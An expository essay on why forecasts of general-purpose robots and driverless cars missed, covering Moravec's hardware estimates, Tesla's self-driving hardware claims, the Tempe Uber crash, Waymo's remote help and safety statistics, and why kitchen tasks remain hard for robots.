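Moravec (1998) gave the argument its most exact form in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He claimed that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster computers. To estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain, he started from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue that scientists understood fairly well. The retina checks about a million regions of an image for edges or movement some ten times a second, which amounts to 10 million detections per second. A good robot-vision program needed at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The human brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so scaling up by weight gave 75 million MIPS for a whole brain. Moravec rounded this to 100 million MIPS,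 or 100 trillion instructions per second.

He called this a risky extrapolation. It assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, and that a computer has to do the same amount to get the same result.

The estimate offered a reason why robots had disappointed people for so long. Researchers' computers had stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades because progress in electronics had made them cheaper and more numerous instead of faster. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether it would then be better to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec's 2003 article gives an answer of sorts, which is that supercomputers might have produced capable robots sooner, but there would have been no point, because an hour of supercomputer time cost at least $500 and the robot would have replaced a driver who earned about $10 an hour. By 2003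 a research robot could have 1,000 MIPS, which Moravec compared to a guppy's brain and thought was enough to guide a robot through an unfamiliar building.

From there he expected robot vacuums to lead to cleaning robots with arms, and those to lead to person-sized "universal robots" that could do almost any simple chore once someone had programmed it. In 1999, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he expected universal robots by 2010. Four years later he wrote "perhaps by 2020", and his estimate of the computing they needed had doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 MIPS. He expected them to handle only the situations that their programs covered, and often to work inefficiently or not at all when circumstances changed.

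Gates's comparison with the personal computer rested partly on prices. A megahertz of processing power cost more than $7,000 in 1970 but only pennies when he wrote, and he expected robot builders to benefit as computer makers had. His essay cites Red Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's team in a desert race for robotic vehicles and thought that "the hardware capability is mostly there" and that the software was now the issue. Gates did not claim that cheap parts were enough, and he wrote that a robot could have trouble telling an open door from a window. He thought the missing ingredient was a common set of programming tools, like the BASIC language that Microsoft had supplied for early personal computers, so that engineers would not have to start from scratch with every robot.

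Microsoft built a toolkit for programming robots, part of which helped a program react to each sensor separately. If a program reads all the sensors in turn and then works through the results, the robot may reach the top of a staircase while the program is still processing old readings. Handling each sensor separately lets the robot brake at once.

Engineers did get their common tools, though mainly from Willow Garage, whose free Robot Operating System became a standard in laboratories and saved them a great deal of work. But nobody knew how to write down the steps for picking any object out of a cluttered sink. BASIC had been so useful on the personal computer partly because users typed in tidy input and programmers already knew the steps for tasks such as adding up a column of figures.

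Optimism had a better basis by 2015. Gill Pratt had just run the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for disaster-response robots. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) compared the state of robotics to a period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified rapidly, perhaps because animals had evolved vision. He pointed to exponential gains in computing, data storage and communications, but relied most on two newer techniques. One was deep learning, in which engineers train a many-layered neural network on millions of examples instead of writing rules for it. The other was cloud robotics, in which every robot learns from the experience of all the others, so a larger fleet should learn faster.

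In a passage that the blog Afflictor quotes, Pratt wrote that it was hard to tell how soon the explosion might occur. He did expect robots to match people at recognising things in the "not-too-distant future". According to the blog's summary, he thought researchers first had to find a way of representing knowledge that robots could apply generally.

None of the three men put the whole argument in these words, and Gates and Pratt held parts of it with reservations. Their reasoning can still be set out as a series of steps:

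1. Processors, sensors and other parts will keep getting much cheaper and better.
2. Weak and expensive hardware is the main obstacle to useful robots.
3. Once the hardware is good enough, researchers will soon find the software.
4. Simple robots will sell, and their sales and experience will help to produce more capable ones.
5. General-purpose robots will therefore arrive soon after adequate hardware, which on Moravec's later estimate meant about 2020.

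The prediction about hardware was correct. Ordinary desktop processors passed 10,000 MIPS in the mid-2000s, about 15 years before the date Moravec gave for his universal robots.

Hardware was the main obstacle for a time. On a 1-MIPS computer, serious analysis of a single image took hours, and no clever program could have made that fast enough to guide a moving robot. But even then, robots needed more than faster computers. In 1995 an experimental Carnegie Mellon vehicle using a 25-MIPS laptop steered itself for more than 95 percent of the way from Washington to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. Engineers have since put millions of times more computing into cars, and most of the effort has gone into the last few percent.

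Faster hardware did not lead to capable software as soon as expected. The computer that Tesla put in its cars from 2019 could perform 144 trillion operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for a human brain. These operations are much simpler than the instructions he counted, and they are useful mainly for running neural networks. But even if a hundred of them count as one of his instructions, the car had over a hundred times the computing power he thought a robot needed for simple chores, and it still couldn't drive without supervision. Moravec had also written that intuition would require both fast processors and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and the processors arrived long before anyone had accumulated that knowledge.

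Software did follow hardware in some areas, first in speech and images. Pratt wrote in his paper that the deep-learning algorithms had existed for some time and began to work very well when researchers had enough computing and training data. Getting a machine to act reliably on what it recognised took longer. Pratt, who now heads the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), is still hopeful but wary. TRI's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up* summarises his view that humanoids are advancing as their AI improves, but that real reasoning, limited data and hype remain problems.

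The expected chain of products hardly got past the robot vacuum. Moravec was right that robots that map a home would reach consumer prices within ten years, and Seegrid, the company he co-founded in 2003, later sold self-navigating vehicles to factories and warehouses. But iRobot, which made the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 without having sold a vacuum with an arm. Roborock launched one that year, 22 years after Moravec described arms for picking things up as the next step. Vacuum sales paid for better vacuums, and no one learned how to make a robot load a dishwasher from millions of floor plans.

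### Tesla's "full self-driving hardware"

In October 2016 Tesla announced in a press release that every car it produced had the hardware needed for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". The equipment included eight cameras, a radar, twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors, and a computer with over 40 times the power of the previous one. Musk told journalists that the hardware was capable of Level 5, according to The Drive. The software would arrive later by wireless update, and customers could pay for it in advance.

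Engineers can't test whether a computer is fast enough for a program until they have the program or something close to it, and nobody had yet written software that could drive a car everywhere without supervision. Tesla was therefore predicting how much computing future software would need, although it stated the prediction as a fact about the car.

Electrek's *Tesla has a new Autopilot ‘2.5’ hardware suite with more computing power* (2017) reports that some people had doubted whether the computer had enough power for Level 5, or enough backup in case part of it failed. Musk had said that Tesla could upgrade it if necessary, and less than a year after the announcement, Tesla was fitting a more powerful version, known as Hardware 2.5.

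Hardware 3 followed in 2019, with a chip Tesla had designed itself. Tesla said the new computer could process camera images 21 times as fast as the previous one, and gave it free to earlier buyers of the Full Self-Driving package. Hardware 4 came in early 2023. In the meantime, Tesla had stopped fitting radar and ultrasonic sensors to new cars, having decided it could do without that part of its 2016 equipment list. But the computer on that list was far too weak for Tesla's current software.

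In April 2026 Musk gave up on Hardware 3 as well. He told investors that it "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", meaning Full Self-Driving with nobody watching the road (Quartz, 2026). About 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras, although not all their owners had bought the software. Some buyers had paid up to $15,000 for it, according to ClubAlfa's *The HW3 ghost*. Bloomberg expected the possible remedies to be costly for Tesla (*Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive*, 2026).

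Musk offered these owners either a discount on a newer car or a replacement of the computer and all the cameras. Electrek (2026) reports that he thought the replacements would require "micro factories" in major cities. Tesla also planned to give Hardware 3 cars a "distilled" version of its latest software by the end of June. Distilling means training a small neural network to imitate a larger one. When an analyst asked in July whether Tesla still intended to upgrade the older cars, Musk made no firm commitment, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026).

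### Was the car's computer too small?

Tesla's admission lends some support to a different explanation for the delay, that hardware was still the obstacle. Language models improved greatly as they grew, and OpenAI's went from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in 2019 to 175 billion in 2020. A car's network could not grow that much, because it has to run on a computer that fits inside the car, costs little and does not drain the battery.

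An electric car's battery limits how much power its computer can use. Tesla designed its 2019 computer to use less than 100 watts. A car that empties a 55-kilowatt-hour battery in ten hours of slow driving uses about 5,500 watts, so a 100-watt computer takes less than 2 percent of the energy. A computer that used ten times as much power would shorten the car's range by about 15 percent, and one that used a hundred times as much would shorten it by nearly two-thirds.

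Musk named a different limit, memory bandwidth, which is how much data a processor can read from its memory each second. He said that Hardware 4 has eight times as much of it as Hardware 3. The processor usually has to read the network's parameters again for every decision, so bandwidth limits both the size of the network and how often it can react. For example, a computer that reads 80 gigabytes per second and makes 20 decisions per second can read at most 4 gigabytes of parameters for each decision. With eight times the bandwidth, it could read 32 gigabytes, if it had enough memory to hold them. A car can't rely on many processors in a data centre, as a chatbot can, because it has to react in a fraction of a second, even where there is no phone signal.

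Computers in cars have improved quickly. Nvidia's Thor chip, which reached production cars in 2025, performs about seven times as many operations per second as Tesla's entire 2019 computer, and some manufacturers install two or three chips of that class. ClubAlfa reports that Tesla plans a computer called AI4 Plus for 2027, with 64 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as its current one. Car computers have still grown much more slowly than language models did in 2020. A car's computer limits the neural network it can run, which probably explains why Tesla cannot make its older cars drive unsupervised.

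It explains less about robotaxis. Waymo started its driverless Phoenix service in 2020 with the computers of the time. Its cars used lidar and served a small area. A taxi company can also spend more on each car's computer than a carmaker can. Early in 2026 each Waymo car was giving about 130 rides a week. At that rate, an extra $10,000 of computing per car would cost about 30 cents a ride over five years. A carmaker that added $1,000 of computing to each of 4 million family cars would spend an extra $4 billion.

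Tesla's taxis are further evidence that self-driving cars had lacked more than an adequate computer. The Austin taxis with no employee on board use Hardware 4, a computer Tesla had been installing in its cars for nearly three years when those taxis started. For most of that time, Tesla had a computer adequate for running them in at least part of one city but lacked the software.

Limited on-board computing explains the delay least well for household robots, which can move slowly, recharge often and send difficult calculations to another machine. In 2007 Gates suggested cheap robots that would leave visual recognition to the family's PC over a wireless link. A robot still needs fast control on board to keep its balance or tighten its grip on a slipping glass, and the MIT researcher Pulkit Agrawal told Quanta Magazine (2026) that humanoids cannot yet handle force and inertia well. But if on-board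 computing had been the main obstacle, household robots should have arrived before driverless taxis, and they are years behind.

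## Why did a car that could drive most miles still need a driver?

Sergey Brin was right that 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, about four years' driving for an American motorist, did not make Google's cars ready in 2012. Most of those miles involved situations the software had handled many times, such as following a lane or stopping at a red light. The person at the wheel was there for rare events, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Each kind is unusual, but there are a great many kinds. If there were 1,000 of them and a car met each one once in 10 million miles, it would meet a rare event every 10,000 miles. Teaching the car to handle one kind would eliminate only a thousandth of these events as a reason to need a driver.

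### A crash in Tempe, step by step

A self-driving system has to perceive its surroundings, predict what others will do, plan a path, follow it, and recognise when it is unsure. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car failed at every one of these steps and hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk.

The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor faults on that trip, according to the US transport safety board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The board's timeline shows how the software then classified her.

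| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
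| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also predicted movement partly from the type of object, and because vehicles normally continue along their lane, it predicted that she would too. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had labelled her a pedestrian for long enough. Fortune (2019) quotes the board as saying that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

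Because of these bad predictions, the software classified the woman as a stationary object and, 1.5 seconds before impact, planned to steer to the right of her. It dropped this plan 0.3 seconds later because she was moving into the planned path.

The system now classed the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not warn the operator during that second. By the end of it, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

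The sensors on Uber's car were good enough to save the woman it killed. The car was about 50 metres away when its software first labelled her a bicycle, and it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour within the braking limits Uber had set. A correct prediction of her path at that moment would have left just enough room.

The changing labels also showed that the software had not identified what was in front of the car. A careful driver who can't make out an object ahead slows down, but the car kept its speed until it began to slow for a right turn on its planned route.

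Uber relied on the operator to catch all of this, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. A safety driver is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, and becomes weaker as the car improves.

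Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and said the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is probably true, but the engineers already knew about this event when they made the change, so the result is little evidence of how the car would have handled a different unusual event.

### Other cars, other surprises

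In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The car had detected the bus, but Cruise explained that its software had wrongly predicted how the rear half would move because the bus was articulated, with a bend in the middle. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (2023) uses the crash to answer people who had argued that a car with lidar, cameras and radar would never do this.

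Later that year, a Cruise robotaxi failed to recognise what had happened in a crash. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath the robotaxi. It then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned underneath (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but a human driver who had just seen someone disappear under the car would probably have stayed put. The following month, Cruise recalled its software because it could pull over after a crash when it should have remained still. Regulators also fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the event.

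A planning failure can be much less dramatic. In November 2025 Brooks found a Waymo trying to squeeze past a delivery truck on his steep San Francisco street while a nine-foot load stuck out from the back of the truck. He walked at the car until it backed away, but it tried twice more. Brooks writes that any human driver would have realised that the truck would later leave uphill, and would have turned round. The Waymo eventually did so, and he infers that a remote employee had told it to.

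Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that in about 95 percent of cases where a self-driving car crashes or gives up control, a person would find the situation routine. His figure sounds like an estimate rather than a count, but it fits these examples, since people know without special training that a bus bends and that a truck will drive away when its driver has finished.

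### The arithmetic of reliability

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A car that drives 99 percent of its miles without a failure has two nines and fails once every 100 miles on average. With three nines, it fails once every 1,000 miles. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving software team, has said that each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before.

A failure rate that one owner would hardly notice can be intolerable in a fleet. Waymo's driverless total rose from over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271.3 million three months later, according to Waymo, which is roughly half a million miles a day.

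| Average miles between failures | One car driving 10,000 miles a year | A fleet driving 500,000 miles a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every five weeks | 500 a day |
| 10,000 | Once a year | 50 a day |
| 100,000 | Once in 10 years | 5 a day |
| 1 million | Once in 100 years | One every 2 days |
| 10 million | Once in 1,000 years | One every 20 days |
| 100 million | Once in 10,000 years | One every 200 days |

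How reliable a car must be depends on what happens when it fails. A robotaxi can block a lane for two minutes fairly often before a city objects. But human drivers crash rarely, so matching their safety record is hard. US figures for 2013 work out to about one reported crash per 530,000 miles, one reported injury per 1.3 million and one death per 92 million.

Each improvement also takes longer to find and check than the one before. To see ten examples of a failure that happens once every 10,000 miles, engineers have to drive about 100,000 miles. If the failure happens once every million miles, they have to drive about 10 million, and then a similar distance again to test a fix.

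A faultless demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a car is reliable. A car that fails once every 100 miles on average would be useless without a driver, yet it would complete a 20-mile demonstration without failing about 82 percent of the time. Someone who watches such a drive and knows nothing else about the car can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than once every 7 miles. The company has also usually chosen the route, and can try again if the first attempt goes badly.

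### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars are involved in no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and that its fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If the true death rate were *r* per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than *r*, the company must drive far enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

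e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) / *r*

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 2.996. Dividing that by the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock reached the same figure. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet, then 55 self-driving cars, had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years. Waymo, at its spring 2026 pace, would need about 18 months to cover the same distance as those 100 cars.

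The 275 million miles are a minimum because the calculation assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers can take far more miles. Kalra and Paddock found that if the car's true death rate were 20 percent lower, a company would need 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. If the rate were only 5 percent lower, it would need 215 billion.

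*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Kalra and Paddock derived the 275-million-mile figure without that curve, so the objection doesn't affect it. They used the curve for their estimates in the billions of miles, but those assume dozens of deaths, enough for the curve to be reasonably accurate.

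Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. A fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries. No company could have shown that its cars matched the human death rate before it removed the driver, and Waymo did not try to. It had to rely on other evidence, as Kalra and Paddock recommended, including simulation and tests of particular scenarios.

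### What narrowed the gap

Waymo improved the software, but it also made the driving easier by limiting where its cars could go. A car that never leaves Phoenix doesn't have to handle black ice, and engineers who know every street in advance can look for difficult junctions before the cars carry passengers through them.

Detailed maps help in a similar way. To make its maps, Uber had people drive a test car along each route while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, signs, traffic lights and buildings. On later trips, the car worked out its exact position by comparing its sensor data with the map. The software could then concentrate on whatever moved or had changed, though somebody had to keep the map up to date. Limits and maps are not enough, because Uber's car in Tempe had both. Uber had restricted it to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 miles per hour and days without heavy rain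 or snow.

Prediction improved when engineers relied less on hand-written rules and more on learned prediction models, which are neural networks trained on recordings of how huge numbers of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians moved. Given the last few seconds of someone's movement, such a model produces several possible paths with a probability for each. Waymo's researchers published one, MultiPath, in 2019. Recordings of city streets include many people crossing in the wrong place, so engineers don't need to write a rule for them. However, a model may predict badly in rare situations because the recordings contain few examples of them.

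Simulation supplies some of the missing examples. Engineers can take a recorded encounter with a pedestrian and replay it thousands of times, making her step out sooner or walk faster, without putting anyone in danger. But the engineers or a program must still come up with each variation, and the simulated people have to behave enough like real ones for the results to apply to real roads.

Remote assistance addresses some of the remaining problems. If a car detects that it needs help and can wait safely where it is, it stops and requests advice, which turns a possible accident into a short delay. Remote assistance would not have helped in Tempe, where the whole event took less than six seconds. The companies have not published enough for outsiders to tell how much each of these measures contributed.

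### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Videos showed several standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo paused the service and brought its cars back to their depots in waves.

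Seven thousand crossings spread evenly over ten hours come to about 12 a minute. With about 70 remote agents on duty, as it had two months later, Waymo could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer. It probably fell behind because the requests came in bursts or took longer than usual to answer. A company can manage with few remote staff as long as its cars get into difficulty at different times for unrelated reasons. A power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once, and each car that waits holds up the traffic behind it.

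Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Brooks thinks Waymo is removing a safety feature because it has too few people to support it. Waymo doesn't say in its account how often staff had been correcting the cars, which would determine whose description is fairer. Brooks also asks what would happen in a large earthquake, when the phone network might fail and staff might have to look after themselves.

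### Does it matter who is in control?

Brooks predicted in 2025 that the rate of human intervention would be the key measure of robotaxis' success, because it would determine whether they make money. The companies do not publish the rate, but he reports a common belief that a car needs help every few miles. Waymo's staffing doesn't rule this out. If its cars drove half a million miles a day and needed help every five miles, staff would get 100,000 requests a day. Having seventy people on duty at any time would be enough to answer them if each request took about a minute.

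Waymo responds to such criticism by saying that its cars always keep control of the driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, describe the service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Waymo gave Senator Markey a similar answer, except for the tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder.

Waymo can be right about this even though its cars still depend on people. Nobody was steering the cars remotely during the power cut, but some stayed stopped in the road because nobody had answered their requests for help. Brooks may be too pessimistic about the cost, though. In early 2026, Waymo had 70 remote staff for 400,000 rides a week, which works out at less than two minutes of staff time per ride. A taxi driver spends far longer on each ride, although Waymo's figure excludes the people who clean, tow and charge the cars.

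Remote help also matters for judging safety, because Waymo's crash record reflects its cars and staff working together. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company cannot claim its cars are safe without disclosing what its remote staff do. Zipper reports that Waymo responded by citing an audit by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which found that its remote assistance followed the industry's best practices. The audit is reassuring about the procedures, but it doesn't show how many crashes the staff prevent.

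### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. The edition that runs to June 2026 covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
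| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crashes that the company must report to the federal road-safety regulator, including crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives extra weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

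The difference varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. This makes sense, because a careful car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but can do much less to avoid being hit from behind.

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers' only in Austin. Waymo had only begun driverless trips there in 2024, so that result probably rests on few miles, and Waymo's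 own later figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes.

Liu told Zipper that the comparison with human drivers is unfair because Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the human figures partly answers this objection, but some city streets are faster than those Waymo mostly uses. Koopman notes that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for about half of their miles in California, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. Those empty miles cannot explain why Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

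Koopman and Liu also object that Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about the current one. Koopman would restart the count after each major update, which would guard against a bad update but make it almost impossible to collect enough miles. Waymo says it tests every major update on roads and in simulation. The concern is still reasonable, because Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and Cummings suspected a faulty update.

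Evidence about deaths is still weak. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, a higher rate than the US average of about one death every 80 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. Average human drivers would have two or more deaths in that distance nearly half the time, so Raifman's comparison is almost no evidence that the cars are dangerous. Waymo has not shown that they prevent deaths either. Its director of safety research, Trent Victor, says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

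In 2023, when Cruise and Waymo had each driven about 5 million miles in San Francisco, Koopman wrote that proving the cars were safe would take more than 100 million miles. He has since estimated that a clear comparison with human drivers on deaths would take about 2 billion. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need about nine more years to reach that total, but it is growing and will probably get there sooner.

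Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. The data do not cover Tesla or Zoox, which have driven far less and published less data. Zipper argues that a lower rate per mile would not guarantee fewer deaths overall, because pleasant and convenient robotaxis may lead people to travel more by car.

### From the kerb to the door

All these figures cover only the drive from kerb to kerb. The passenger still has to find the car, fasten the seat belt, check for cyclists before opening the door and walk to the house. Passengers don't always check carefully. A San Francisco cyclist has sued Waymo, claiming to have hit the opening door of a Waymo that was blocking a bike lane and then been struck by a second one.

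A parcel can do none of this, so automating the driving is worth much less to a delivery company than to a taxi company. Driving is most of a taxi driver's job, but a courier with 150 stops in an eight-hour shift has just over three minutes for each, and spends part of that time finding the right box, carrying it up the steps, working out which bell to ring and deciding where to leave it if nobody answers. A driverless van saves no wages if the courier still has to ride along to do these things, although the courier might sort parcels between stops.

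A delivery company can do without a courier only if the customer comes out to the van, which requires someone to be at home, or if a machine carries the parcel. The machine would have to pick up the right parcel without dropping or crushing it, then cope with gates, steps and dogs.

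## Why is making a sandwich hard for a robot?

Brooks points out that a nine-year-old could carry most parcels from a van to an unfamiliar porch, but he has yet to see a robot do anything close to that, even in a laboratory. A parcel is at least a stiff box, whereas making a peanut butter sandwich requires a robot to handle soft bread, a crinkly bag, a closed jar, a sticky paste and a knife. In 2011, researchers in Munich had robots prepare a sandwich from ingredients the researchers had set out beforehand. People would want a household robot to make one in their own kitchen on almost any day, starting with the bread in a cupboard.

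### From the cupboard to the plate

| Step | What the robot has to do | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bread | Open cupboards and recognise a bag behind other food | It takes the bag of rolls |
| Open the bag | Find the clip or tie on clear, shiny plastic | It tears the bag |
| Separate two slices | Grip one soft slice lightly | It crushes the slice or lifts three |
| Open the jar | Hold the jar still with one hand and twist the lid with the other | The jar turns with the lid |
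| Spread | Scoop the paste and press the knife lightly as it moves | The knife tears the bread |
| Stack | Line up the second slice and let go | The slice sticks to the gripper |
| Cut | Hold the sandwich still while sawing | The filling squeezes out |
| Clean up | Close the jar and bag, wipe the knife and the worktop | Peanut butter stays on the gripper |

Finding the bread is mainly a problem of seeing. Many robots measure distance with cameras that send out light and detect what comes back. Clear plastic lets much of that light through and polished metal reflects it elsewhere, so the robot may misjudge where the bag or the knife is. Taking things out of cupboards is also difficult. *SLA* (2026) reports tests of a robot model in a simulated kitchen, with 150 trials of each task. The robot closed a drawer in 97.3 percent of trials but moved an object from a cabinet to the counter in only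 21.3 percent. It turned the stove on in 49.3 percent of trials and off in 22.7 percent.

Spreading peanut butter takes the right amount of force. Cold peanut butter resists the knife more than warm, and soft bread tears more easily than toast. A person feels the resistance and eases off, but a robot without force sensors has to judge the pressure from how the knife and the bread look.

Soft things are also hard to describe to a computer. A closed jar's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, but no short list of numbers can describe the shape of a half-open bread bag. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, compares a wooden block, which can rest on any of six sides, with a towel, which can bunch up in countless ways.

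The robot also has to notice its own mistakes, some of which are hard to see in a sandwich. Once the top slice is on, the cameras cannot see whether there is any filling underneath, so the robot has to remember whether it has already spread some. *KEMO* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots, uses a sandwich as one of its tests for this reason. The robot succeeds only if it adds salad sauce, a slice of bread, honey mustard sauce and another slice, in that order. The researchers lay the bread slices on the table beforehand, so the robot does not have to get them out of a cupboard or a bag, and the test does not include cleaning up.

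### Twenty steps at 95 percent

Suppose making a sandwich takes 20 separate movements, such as gripping the lid or lifting the knife, and the robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per step, the chance rises to 82 percent. To finish nine sandwiches in ten, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

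This assumes that one mistake ruins the sandwich, and people make mistakes in the kitchen all the time without going hungry. They notice that the lid has slipped and grip it again. If *p* is the chance of success at one step, and *d* is the share of failures that the robot notices and can undo, then one retry raises the chance of getting past that step to

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

| Success at each step | All 20 steps, no retries | Robot catches half its errors and retries once | Robot catches every error and retries once |
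|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 12 percent | 32 percent | 82 percent |
| 95 percent | 36 percent | 59 percent | 95 percent |
| 99 percent | 82 percent | 90 percent | 99.8 percent |

A robot that makes a mistake on one step in ten but corrects every mistake does as well as one that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred and never notices. Engineers can therefore gain as much from teaching a robot to recover from mistakes as from making its movements more accurate.

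The table overstates how much retries help, because the second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. A robot that can't see a clear plastic clip will probably not see it ten seconds later. Some errors, such as smashing a jar, are also permanent. Epoch AI counts cooking as especially hard partly because timing makes errors unrecoverable. An overcooked egg, for example, can't be cooked again. On the other hand, failures may cluster. If poor light spoils several steps in the same attempt and none in the others, the robot finishes more sandwiches than the simple multiplication suggests.

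A cooking test in *Vela* (2026) gives an idea of how hard kitchen work is for a robot. A wheeled robot with two arms had to cook an egg cake in four stages, starting with ladling batter into a pan. In ten trials of each stage, it succeeded 67.5 percent of the time on average, more often than two rival models. If the stages were independent, it would complete all four in a row at most about 21 percent of the time.

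### From towels to trousers

Laundry folding has the longest record of measured progress. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed Willow Garage's PR2 robot to fold towels it had not handled before. The robot picked up a crumpled towel, turned it in front of its cameras and searched the images for corners. It kept regripping the towel until it held two neighbouring corners, then pulled the edge straight and folded the towel on a table. It succeeded in all 50 trials, taking about 25 minutes per towel.

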